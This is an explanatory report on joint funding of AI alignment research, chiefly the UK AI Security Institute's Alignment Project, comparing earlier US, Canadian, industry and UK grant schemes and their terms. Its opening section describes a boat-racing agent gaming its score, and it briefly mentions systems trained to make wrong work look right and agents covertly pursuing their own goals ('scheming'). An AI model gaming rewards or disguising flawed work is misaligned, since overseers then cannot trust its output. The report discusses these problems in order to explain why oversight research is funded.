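# International co-funding of alignment research: the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and similar programmes

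## What joint funding of alignment research means

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend and stay under human oversight, even when they become more capable than their overseers. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and philanthropies have jointly funded some of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched the largest such arrangement so far, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. The fund grew to over £27 million as more backers joined.

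### A misaligned system

Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2016 when they trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for its score, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove the boat in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats, and never finished the race. It scored about 20% higher than human players did on average.

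That program did what it was trained to do, but the training rewarded the wrong thing. The mistake was obvious to anyone watching the screen. The problem is more serious when a system does work that its overseers can only partly check, such as writing a very large piece of software. Training that rewards whatever looks right to a reviewer may then produce a system that is good at making its work look right, even when it is wrong.

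Nobody has a method that they can show will work in that situation. In November 2026, AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). That month, AISI also wrote to the prime minister that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development" (reproduced by Liam Byrne MP in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had already written in his 2024 essay *Why I joined AISI* that every technical approach to safety still had milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it. He was hopeful about many of them, given enough time, but doubted that there would be enough.

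### Why each funder can wait for the others

A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep people out. Oil is both. Fish in the open ocean are rivalrous but not excludable, because nobody can fence them off. An academic journal is excludable, since the publisher can charge for access, but it is not rivalrous, because readers do not use it up. A stable climate is neither, which makes it a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) use examples like these in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* and argue that the knowledge from safety research is often a public good too. The research itself requires money, computers and specialists, which are rivalrous, but once a paper describes the resulting technique, any developer in any country can copy it.

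A company that pays for such a technique therefore bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit. It also loses time, and Irving describes constant market pressure on AI companies to put speed before caution. A government faces a similar problem. If it pays for research that makes AI systems safer everywhere, most of the people who benefit live in other countries.

Suppose two governments and a foundation are each deciding whether to put £10 million into alignment research, and every £1 of research produces results worth 60p to each of them, whoever paid. Together they get £1.80 of value for every £1 spent, so the research is well worth doing. But the funder who spends the £1 gets only 60p of that value, which is less than it spent.

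| Funders who pay | Total spent | Benefit to each funder | Net result for a funder who pays | Net result for a funder who does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £0 | – | £0 |
| One | £10m | £6m | −£4m | +£6m |
| Two | £20m | £12m | +£2m | +£12m |
| Three | £30m | £18m | +£8m | – |

A funder is £4 million better off keeping its money, whatever the other two do. If both of the others pay, for instance, it gets £12 million by staying out and £8 million by joining. If all three funders reason this way, they pay nothing and get nothing, although they would all have preferred the £8 million each would get if all three paid.

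A joint fund can get them there, but only if it changes the choice that each one faces. Suppose each promises its £10 million on condition that the other two pay as well. Holding out is now worth nothing, because the fund collapses, and £8 million against nothing is an easy decision. A fund that goes ahead with whoever turns up does not have this effect: the £12 million for staying out is still on the table. (It may have other attractions, such as a say in what gets studied.)

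Real funders also differ. Suppose one of the governments has more at stake and values the results of each £1 at £1.20. It will pay alone, since £10 million brings it £12 million, and the other two will benefit without paying. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough means and interest to provide a public good regardless of what others contribute. One keen funder can therefore be enough to start the research. But it will stop too early, once another £1 brings it less than £1, even if the three together would gain from more spending.

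The case for joint funding is strongest for openly published research that improves nobody's product. Some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, as Irving says of the work done inside companies, and a company has a commercial reason to pay for that. A state may want to keep such work secret, which Blomquist and colleagues count among the main difficulties of treating AI safety as a public good. Nobody has measured the 60p, either. For a given piece of research it could be close to zero, and then the research would not be worth funding however the cost was shared.

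The table is also based on the assumption that each £10 million is new. If one government would have spent its £10 million on alignment anyway, the fund announces £30 million but adds only £20 million of research. This is a problem of additionality, the extent to which a grant pays for work that would not otherwise have happened. The same doubt applies to a researcher who would have done the same project on someone else's grant. Additionality is hard to observe because it depends on what would have happened without the grant, and a fund's headline total is no evidence of it.

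### The British and Canadian institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It describes its job as giving governments a scientific understanding of the dangers of advanced AI. Its more than 100 technical staff test AI models for dangerous abilities and do their own research on safeguards and alignment. In its spending plans, DSIT (2025) put AISI's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations. The Alignment Project's total funding from all its backers, £27 million, is less than half of AISI's budget for any one of those years.

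The Canadian AI Safety Institute is younger and smaller. The federal government set it up in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes the institute's two arms. One carries out projects for the government, including joint tests of AI models with other countries' institutes. The other gives grants to Canadian and foreign researchers through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which brings researchers together across institutions and countries.

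The CIFAR programme has C$27 million. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that it would start with known and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term danger from AI much more intelligent than people. Alignment research deals largely with that longer-term danger, so Canada's programme did not begin as an alignment fund. It also grew slowly, with C$2.4 million in awards for 2025, according to Davidson (2026) in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. In June 2026 a new federal strategy pledged C$50 million for the Canadian institute. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, does not specify whether this is in addition to the C$50 million from 2024, so the article leaves the amount of new money unclear.

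### Ways of pooling research money

Funders who want to pay for research together usually issue a joint call, a single invitation for proposals with one set of rules. They then have to decide whose money goes to whom. European research agencies have done this for years and have official terms for the options. The terms come from a project called ERA-LEARN. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, ERA-LEARN guides networks of national funders in running joint calls.

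In a "real common pot" (from here on, a "common pot"), funders commit their money to one agreed budget, and a central unit pays it out. They accept the decisions of a joint body, which picks the best proposals "irrespective of nationality or place of residence" (ERA-LEARN, *Distribution and monitoring of funds*), so British taxpayers' money may fund research in Toronto.

In a "virtual common pot", funders share one call for proposals but keep control of their own money. ERA-LEARN explains that each funder normally pays successful applicants directly and then monitors them itself. A plainer name for this is coordinated funding.

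Real and virtual common pots can fund different projects. Suppose three countries put in £3 million each, every project costs £1 million, and reviewers rank the proposals. The best nine include five from country A, three from B and one from C. A real common pot pays for all nine. In a virtual one, A pays for its best three and runs out of money, B pays for its three, and C pays for its one. Two of the nine best projects get nothing, while C has £2 million left to save or spend on weaker proposals. Actual European calls are more easily disrupted, because a project typically joins teams from several countries, and if one funder runs out of money, it can hold up partners whose own funders still have some.

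The "mixed mode" is a response to this problem. National funders keep their own budgets, and the European Union adds a further sum. Part of that sum tops up the national budgets in proportion, and ERA-LEARN's *Mixed funding mode* advises keeping the rest for "gap filling", which in the example would pay for A's two stranded projects. ERA-LEARN's *Distribution of EU financial contribution in cofunded calls* notes that a strictly proportional split guarantees each funder a fixed return but can shorten the list of funded projects, while using all the EU money to fill gaps usually gives the longest list but guarantees no funder a return. A fairly small shared sum may be enough. VoxEU's *Joint programming in European science and technology policy* describes a simulation by Hünermund and Czarnitzki of Eurostars, a European programme for research by smaller companies. In the simulation, putting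 the Commission's 25% share into a real common pot avoided a large part of the extra cost of the programme's virtual one.

Virtual pots fund worse projects, which makes the research less efficient, but funders may use them because they make a coalition easier to assemble. In the earlier example, each of the three funders got back 60p per £1, too little to make paying worthwhile. If each funder's money goes only to researchers at home, and it values the resulting jobs and training at 50p per £1, its return rises to £1.10 and it joins voluntarily.

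Companies often make in-kind contributions, which are non-cash support in the form of cloud credits (prepaid time on a company's computers), access to models, or staff time. For a planned AI Biosecurity Lab, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised £100 million of public money alongside up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits are nominally worth up to twice the public money, but adding the two into one total hides how they differ. Credits cannot pay a salary, and providing them may cost a company much less than their list price. Their worth to a researcher depends on what that researcher would otherwise have bought. For work that needs a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), access may be worth more than money, because the work may be impossible without the company's consent.

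In a joint laboratory, members pay for one institution with its own staff and equipment, as member states do at CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. An alignment laboratory of this kind would employ its researchers, run its own computers and train or hold its own models. A grant fund's researchers, by contrast, stay at their universities and companies and borrow or rent what they need. The fund's backers can leave after a round, and if they dislike the direction of the work, their main remedy is to write the next call for proposals differently. The members of a laboratory would first have to agree on a site, a director and rules about who may see the results, and then keep paying for years. In return, they could move people from one problem to another in a week and study a model without asking its developer.

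### Which programmes count

Joint funding here means that more than one government, or a government together with private funders, pays for alignment research or closely related safety research. Cooperation without shared research funding does not count. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026, but Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) lists only information-sharing, technical standards and possible staff exchanges, with no money for researchers. The Biosecurity Lab has public and private backers, but its subject is neither alignment nor closely related safety research. CIFAR's grants are a national programme when Canada alone pays for them. Canada's part in joint funding dates from July 2025, when the Government of Canada (2025) announced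 that it would invest in alignment research together with the United Kingdom.

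## Shared safety funds before the Alignment Project, 2023 to mid-2025

Governments, companies and foundations funded AI safety research in several ways before the Alignment Project. Most of the money went to problems other than alignment, and the funders rarely decided together how to spend it.

### The US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy

In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, opened a call for proposals named Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It offered $20 million, split equally between two financial years. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder whose areas of work include risks from advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, reported that the call had taken a year to negotiate and that Open Philanthropy's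 support was "essential to creating this opportunity" (*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*). If that is right, $5 million of private money helped bring in $15 million of federal money.

Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, had almost no say in how NSF spent the money. Under the terms in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the agency ran the review and chose the winners. The two philanthropies could watch the review and read the proposals, the unsigned reviews and the grantees' later reports. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. All the money sat in one budget, as in a common pot, but NSF alone controlled it.

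Only US institutions could apply. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Applicants had to define "safe" precisely for their system, list the conditions under which the system would meet that definition, and plan how to test whether it did. Tests for larger projects had to include experiments on a real system.

NSF took a broad view of safety. Its examples of bad behaviour included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which fits the CoastRunners boat. They also included crashes, wrong predictions and misplaced confidence in unfamiliar situations, in fields from medicine to finance. NSF ruled out research on defending systems against attackers, and research that made a system safer only by making it better at its ordinary task.

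In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most deal with machines built for narrow tasks. A University of Virginia team looks for rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then uses them to improve the software. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley work mainly on power systems, and a Princeton group is building a supervisor that watches a robot and steps in when it is about to do something unsafe. Two projects are closer to alignment as AISI uses the word. A Harvard project seeks mathematical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour, and a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois develops ways to check and enforce safety constraints on a model's output.

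Grants in that round averaged about $1 million, so those two projects together probably received around $2 million. If NSF chose similarly in the second round, the whole programme funded about $4 million of research close to alignment, which is less than Open Philanthropy's $5 million. The programme could still have been worth funding, because better monitoring and robustness may help with advanced AI too, and a federal call reaches academics who would not think of applying to a philanthropy. But a funder that cared only about alignment might have done better by making the grants itself.

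The second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. The longest grants from the first round can run until 2027.

### The AI companies' fund

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. Their partners were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the total at over $10 million but did not break it down by funder, so it is unclear how much the companies paid.

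This was the closest of the early programmes to a shared fund, because competing companies paid into one budget and an outside body, the Meridian Institute, administered it. No government contributed, so it was not joint funding in the sense used here. An advisory committee supported Meridian. Its planned members were independent experts, people with grantmaking experience, and experts from AI companies, whose models the grantees would test.

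The fund's main purpose was to improve evaluations, which test what a model can do, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The companies presented the fund as part of keeping their promise to the White House to make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their systems. Evaluations matter to alignment because developers need some way to tell whether a technique has worked, but finding a dangerous ability in a model does not remove it.

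Meridian invited the first grantees itself instead of holding an open competition. The Frontier Model Forum's April 2024 announcement, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, limited the money to research on "deployed versions" of the most advanced general-purpose models. This excluded unreleased models, including the intermediate versions produced during training, which would be useful to researchers studying how a model comes to pursue the wrong goal.

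For its second round, which was competitive, the fund asked in late 2024 for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and synthetic content. It received more than 100, and in December 2025 the Forum named 11 grantees who shared over $5 million. The projects listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* are mostly about misuse. For example, SecureBio tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and Morgan State University compares how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Two of the 11 are clearly alignment projects: Apollo Research's monitors for "scheming", in which an AI agent covertly pursues goals of its own, and a project at the Institute for Decentralized AI on overseeing large networks of agents.

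Meridian, the fund's independent administrator, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum took over, so the companies' own industry body now manages grants for testing their models. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* still lists the fund's size as "$10 million+", the 2023 figure, and describes the remaining money as reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems. The fund has made two rounds of grants in three years.

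### The international network's pledges

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its first research agenda was about synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video made by AI. The members were worried about fraud, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child abuse material. The agenda was not about alignment, because in these cases the AI system usually does what its user wants and the harm comes from the user's intent.

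The network announced more than $11 million for this research. NIST, the US standards agency, listed the pledges in a fact sheet on the network's launch (2024):

| Who pledged | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, the US aid agency | $3.8m | One year, for safe AI in partner countries, including some research on synthetic content |
| Knight Foundation | $3m | Research that fits the agenda |
| South Korea | $1.8m a year | Four years, $7.2m in all |
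| Australia | $1.42m a year | Through its national science agency |
| AI Safety Fund | $1m | Safeguards against harmful model outputs |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25m | For 2025 |

These come to $11.27 million if South Korea and Australia each count for one year. With all four Korean years, the total is $16.67 million. Either figure overstates the new money for the subject. USAID's pledge, the largest for a single year, also covered training and the use of AI in the countries it worked with. The AI Safety Fund's $1 million was already part of that fund's $10 million, so anyone who adds the two headline totals counts it twice. The fund did ask for proposals on synthetic content, but none of the 11 project titles it announced in December 2025 mentions the subject. (The pledge's wording is loose enough to cover work on safeguards in general.)

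Seven of the ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, including Britain and Canada, pledged no money. The other three kept control of their own money and set their own rules. There was no shared call for proposals, so the arrangement was looser than even coordinated funding. Supporters of the network's *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* would consult it when planning their work, but it did not require any of them to spend money.

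The network then moved away from funding research. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the stated aim as helping the science of testing keep up with AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members had already agreed on some basics, such as deciding what a test is for before designing it and describing the method fully enough for others to repeat it.

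In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice for independent testers. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full abilities. None of these three announcements mentions the 2024 pledges. Sharing methods costs little and needs no agreement about whose researchers get paid, which may be why it lasted.

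### Canada's grants

Canada had set up its own institute, with its C$27 million research programme at CIFAR, eight days before the network's launch. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, reported that CIFAR would steer the programme with guidance from a council of researchers and representatives of CIFAR, the National Research Council and the country's three national AI institutes (the Vector Institute in Toronto, Mila in Montréal and Amii in Edmonton).

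The first ten grants came in June 2025. Each was worth C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. Every project included at least one researcher from Mila, Amii or Vector, which also have seats on the council. The programme therefore mainly paid people who were already close to it, though this would be hard to avoid because Canada has deliberately gathered its AI researchers in three places.

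Three of the ten projects were about alignment, based on the descriptions in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025). Gillian Hadfield uses debate to assess and improve how AI agents reason about social norms. Yoshua Bengio trains a model to find the hidden reasons behind statements, with the long-term aim of building a monitor that could act as a guardrail for AI agents. Sheila McIlraith turns written instructions, such as a staff training manual, into formal rules that an agent's behaviour can be checked against. The other seven projects include a tool for detecting foreign disinformation and a safety system, including a flight recorder, for automated chemistry laboratories.

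In November 2025 CIFAR added two larger projects, each with C$700,000 over two years (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). One is on protecting courts from fake evidence made with AI, and the other is on reducing AI systems' bias against dialects. Together with the first ten projects, they account for all of the C$2.4 million that Davidson gave as the programme's 2025 total. The three alignment grants make up C$300,000 of that, or one-eighth.

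The programme grew in 2026. In February, Canada's four projects in the Alignment Project brought the programme's total to 16 (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In March, CIFAR awarded over C$1 million to eight projects in the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). Most of these study persuasion, misinformation or regulation. One, led from the University of Waterloo, uses voting methods from economics so that a community can steer a model's behaviour according to how strongly its members feel.

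By then, nearly a year and a half after the programme began, CIFAR had announced grants worth roughly C$4 million, about 15% of its C$27 million. When the government promised the institute more money that June, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) specifically mentioned its ability to evaluate AI models but made no similar promise about research grants.

### AISI's first two schemes

AISI also gave grants before the Alignment Project. The British government announced the first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, with a budget of £8.5 million. Applications opened that October for a first phase of £4 million, to fund about 20 projects at up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

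"Systemic" safety largely excluded alignment. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) contrasts it with "model safety", which tries to make AI models themselves less dangerous. Systemic safety takes the models as they are and protects the systems around them, such as hospitals, banks and the electricity supply. The leader of a funded project had to work in Britain, but up to 30% of the money could go to partners abroad.

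AISI made the final choice, but the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, two public funding bodies, ran the competition. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes how it worked. More than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, a panel of experts assessed the survivors, and AISI picked 20, about one in 15 of the original applicants. (AISI had warned applicants that it might use a partial lottery in the first cut if too many people applied.)

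Among the winners, a researcher at Nottingham is designing a way for organisations to investigate AI failures and learn from them. A Glasgow and Edinburgh team studies the privacy risks of smart glasses and other wearable AI, and several groups study how AI agents cooperate or compete. The project closest to alignment, at Oxford, is about how AI systems should handle hard choices.

AISI saw this round as a trial. It planned to use the results to choose larger projects for a second phase, funded with the remaining £4.5 million. In mid-2025 it listed the scheme as closed, with the 20 projects under way, and gave no date for the next phase.

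The second scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with £5 million and was much closer to the Alignment Project than the first scheme was. According to Business Wales' *Challenge Fund*, university and non-profit researchers in any country could apply for £50,000 to £200,000 to work on alignment, control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned), safeguards against misuse, or societal resilience.

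It was also faster. Under the rules in the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants first sent a short expression of interest and heard back within two to four weeks. AISI then assigned each shortlisted applicant one of its researchers as a research sponsor, who helped improve the full proposal over about two weeks. AISI made its decision within another four weeks. Applicants got expert help, but this meant AISI's staff helped shape the proposals AISI was judging.

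Once the work began, AISI paid monthly in arrears as projects met their milestones. A small non-profit may find it harder than a university to wait for its money, but AISI would consider only a single advance payment, in exceptional cases.

The fund also tried to address additionality. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, ministers promised to prioritise work that would not happen without the grant. This is the right test, but the evidence for it comes mainly from applicants, who all have an incentive to say their work depends on the grant.

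Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's public listing of contracts and grants, gives 1 August 2025 as the fund's closing date. By then the Alignment Project was open.

### What the early schemes lacked

The table compares the six programmes. A project counts as alignment if its title or summary is about getting general-purpose AI models or agents to do what people intend, or keeping them under human control. Some cases are debatable. For instance, one of Canada's first ten grants helps programmers keep control of AI coding tools, but it is not counted because it is mostly about designing a better interface.

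| Programme | Funders | Sum | Form of pooling | Share on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | $20m | One budget, controlled by NSF | 2 of 11 projects in the first round |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and philanthropies | Over $10m | Common pot, without governments | 2 of 11 projects in the second round |
| Network pledges | Three governments, two philanthropies and the AI Safety Fund | Over $11m | Separate budgets, shared agenda | None |
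| CIFAR programme | Canada | C$27m | None: national programme | 3 of 12 projects in 2025 |
| Systemic Safety Grants | UK | £8.5m, £4m of it in the first phase | None: national programme | 1 of 20 projects |
| Challenge Fund | UK | £5m | None: national programme | One of four subjects |

Eight of the 54 projects in these lists were about alignment. Most of the funders had set out to pay for something else.

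Separate initiatives already had much of what an international alignment fund would need. NSF offered grants of over $1 million, but only to Americans. The Challenge Fund accepted applicants from any country, but a single government financed it and grants were capped at £200,000. The AI companies had paid into a fund with their competitors, but mainly for tests of products they had already released. The network had ten members but no joint budget.

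Only the NSF programme offers evidence that one funder's money brought in another's. The terms that NIST listed for the network do not make any government's pledge conditional on pledges from the others.

The earlier funds also gave limited support for computing. Canada's first grants covered a year's salary for one or two postdoctoral researchers, which left little for experiments on large AI models, and the Challenge Fund offered help with computing only case by case. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reported that the Alignment Project opened with grants of up to £1 million per project, five times the Challenge Fund's limit, and up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services.

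## The launch in July 2025: funders, contributions and rules

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with nine partners and a fund of over £15 million. Researchers could apply for grants and free computing time, and companies could seek money from private investors. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists all nine partners but does not break the total down by funder.

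### What each funder gave

Only Canada and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, said how much they would contribute. AWS offered up to £5 million in credits. The Government of Canada promised C$1 million from the Canadian AI Safety Institute through CIFAR, and the British list includes the institute and CIFAR as separate partners. Davidson, writing for CIFAR, described the sum as "up to" C$1 million and said it was reserved for Canadian research.

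The Safe AI Fund invests in start-ups and belongs to Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The fund normally begins by putting $100,000 into a company (McKay, *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*). A notice to founders, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, gave a wider range for the Alignment Project, from $100,000 to $1–2 million per company. Nobody published a total for these investments. Schmidt Sciences (2025) wrote that the project would "seek venture capital", so at least some of the investors had probably not yet committed.

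Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, did not disclose the size of its contribution. It already had an AI safety programme, which had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects since February 2025. It did not say whether its support for the Alignment Project would come out of that programme's funding or be in addition to it.

Anthropic published no figure either. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that both AWS and Anthropic would provide computing, but the British announcement names only AWS as a provider. AISI later told applicants that it had a compute budget with AWS "and other providers", which is consistent with Transformer's report but does not confirm it.

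The other two public bodies, both British, are UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs riskier projects. Their representatives welcomed the launch without mentioning money. The head of UKRI's engineering council talked about "coordinating our efforts", and ARIA's specialist looked forward to "opportunities to partner". Either body may have paid into the project or just coordinated its existing programmes with it. ARIA's own Safeguarded AI programme had £59 million, as Transformer noted, nearly four times as much as the whole Alignment Project.

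| Founding funder | What it is | Published contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | British government | None, although it led the project and supplied staff |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR | Canadian government institute and its research partner | C$1m, for research in Canada |
| AWS | Cloud computing company | Up to £5m in credits |
| Anthropic | AI company | None |
| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropy | None |
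| Halcyon Futures | Non-profit that backs new AI safety organisations | None |
| Safe AI Fund | Start-up investor | No total; usually $100,000 per company at first |
| UKRI | British public research funder | None |
| ARIA | British public research funder | None |

The most important missing figure is AISI's own contribution. Without it, nobody outside the coalition can work out how much the partners added to what Britain would have spent alone.

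### One total in three currencies

The UK government announced "over £15 million", the Canadian government announced C$29 million, which it converted to £15.9 million, and Schmidt Sciences announced "up to $20 million". These are almost certainly the same sum, since £15 million was worth about $20 million at the time. The only real difference is that the UK government gave the total as a minimum and Schmidt Sciences gave it as a maximum. The largest grant was also given in three currencies, as £1 million, C$1.8 million and $1.3 million.

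Canada contributed C$1 million (roughly £550,000), about 3.4% of the C$29 million total. This was less than the C$1.8 million a single project could receive.

The announcements do not make clear whether the total includes AWS's credits. The Canadian government named AWS as a member of the coalition behind the C$29 million "investment", and credits are the only thing AWS is known to have given, which suggests the total includes them. But Davidson said the fund would provide the credits "in addition" to its grants. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, also describes the £15 million as money "available for distribution to awarded research proposals" and mentions the compute budget separately.

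The credits were therefore probably on top of the fund's total, which would make the whole offer nominally worth nearly £21 million, not counting any investment in companies. If the total included the credits, the fund had only about £10.9 million for everything else, and Canada's share of that was 5%.

Even the lower figure was large for this field. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder of such work and Transformer's own main funder, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The comparison slightly overstates the Alignment Project's relative size, because some of its grants could run for two years.

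### From application to decision

DSIT ran a single online portal for all applicants, whichever funder might pay them. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, divides the process into two stages.

| Step | Date in 2025 | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Send an expression of interest | By 10 September | Applicant |
| Choose the shortlist | By 17 September | AISI's research sponsors |
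| Write the full proposal | By 15 October | Applicant, with a research sponsor's help |
| Assess the proposal | October and November | A separate panel, and any funder that wanted to |
| Decide | 5–19 November | A selection board |

In the expression of interest, applicants had 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for what they would produce and when, and 200 for the budget. They could also list five earlier pieces of work. AISI first checked that applicants were eligible. Its research sponsors then judged whether each idea was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. AISI allowed one week for both steps.

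Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks, much as in the earlier Challenge Fund. The sponsor could suggest changes to the aims, methods and budget, and read the proposal before submission. This time, AISI kept sponsors off the panel that assessed the finished proposals, to avoid "advocacy bias". The sponsors still had a lot of influence because they had chosen which ideas reached the panel.

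A proposal had to pass all five criteria. Each funder could also review and score it against its own criteria, and the selection board then made the final decision. When it published these rules, AISI did not name the panel or board members or explain how a funder's own scores would count. Presumably a funder could refuse to pay for a project it disliked, but it is unclear from the rules whether it could also fund one that the panel had rejected.

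Anyone with a suitable host organisation could apply from any country. PhD students could join a team but could not lead one unless their university employed them. AISI offered to help independent researchers find an organisation to receive and manage their grant. It welcomed people who were new to alignment but warned that applicants without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to win funding. It would not pay for training.

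AISI recommended that Alignment Project projects in general last six to 24 months, but that those it funded directly last four to six months. Four months is very short for academic research, and one questioner pointed out that recruitment could take up much of that time. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetable, and that it would try to accommodate those who needed to start as late as March 2026.

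It did not explain why its own grants had a shorter limit. One reason may have been the British government's financial year, which ends on 31 March. A project approved in November and started in December would have had four months until then.

### Contracts and payment

Each successful applicant's organisation signed a contract with the funder of its project. DSIT published the standard contract for projects it funded and warned that other members of the coalition might use different terms. The rules below therefore apply to the British government's grants but may not apply to Canada's or Schmidt Sciences'.

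As in the Challenge Fund, DSIT pays in arrears, with at most one advance payment, in exceptional cases. The recipient must first pay for a month's work itself, and DSIT must be satisfied that the work is complete. The recipient has until the tenth working day of the following month to send a claim, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving it. A non-profit whose project costs £50,000 a month and begins in January would send its first claim in mid-February. Even if DSIT approved the claim at once, the non-profit might not receive the money until mid-March, when it would have spent about £125,000.

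The grant covers all eligible costs, including salaries. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, applicants could claim nothing for overheads such as rent and administration, add a flat 20% of labour costs, or submit their own calculation. The grant cannot pay for lobbying or for equipment that will mainly be useful after the project ends.

DSIT keeps considerable control after signing the contract. It can change the work or the size of the grant with reasonable written notice, and either side can end the contract with 30 working days' notice, about six weeks. A recipient must tell DSIT if it wants to top up the grant with money from elsewhere, and DSIT can refuse. The contract also ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. These terms protect taxpayers, but they make it risky for a university to hire someone specifically for the project,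 because DSIT will not cover the cost of dismissing staff if it withdraws.

British subsidy law adds another restriction. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 treats an organisation as an enterprise if it sells goods or services on a market. AISI told enterprises that they might be ineligible if they had received more than £315,000 in small public subsidies over the previous three financial years. Universities and non-profits are generally exempt, but AISI said that a research body that sells AI models might count as an enterprise. DSIT's contract also requires every recipient to confirm that the funded work itself is not commercial.

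Companies therefore had a separate route. Applicants gave their type of organisation on the form, and some coalition members were willing to consider businesses. Companies should expect extra terms from those funders, according to *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official grant listing. A company might receive an investment in return for a stake in the business, whereas a university or non-profit would receive a grant.

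### Ownership and publication

Researchers own what they produce with a DSIT grant. In return, they give DSIT a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use all the material from the project to support other projects. DSIT can reproduce it, publish it, sell it or pass these rights on to others.

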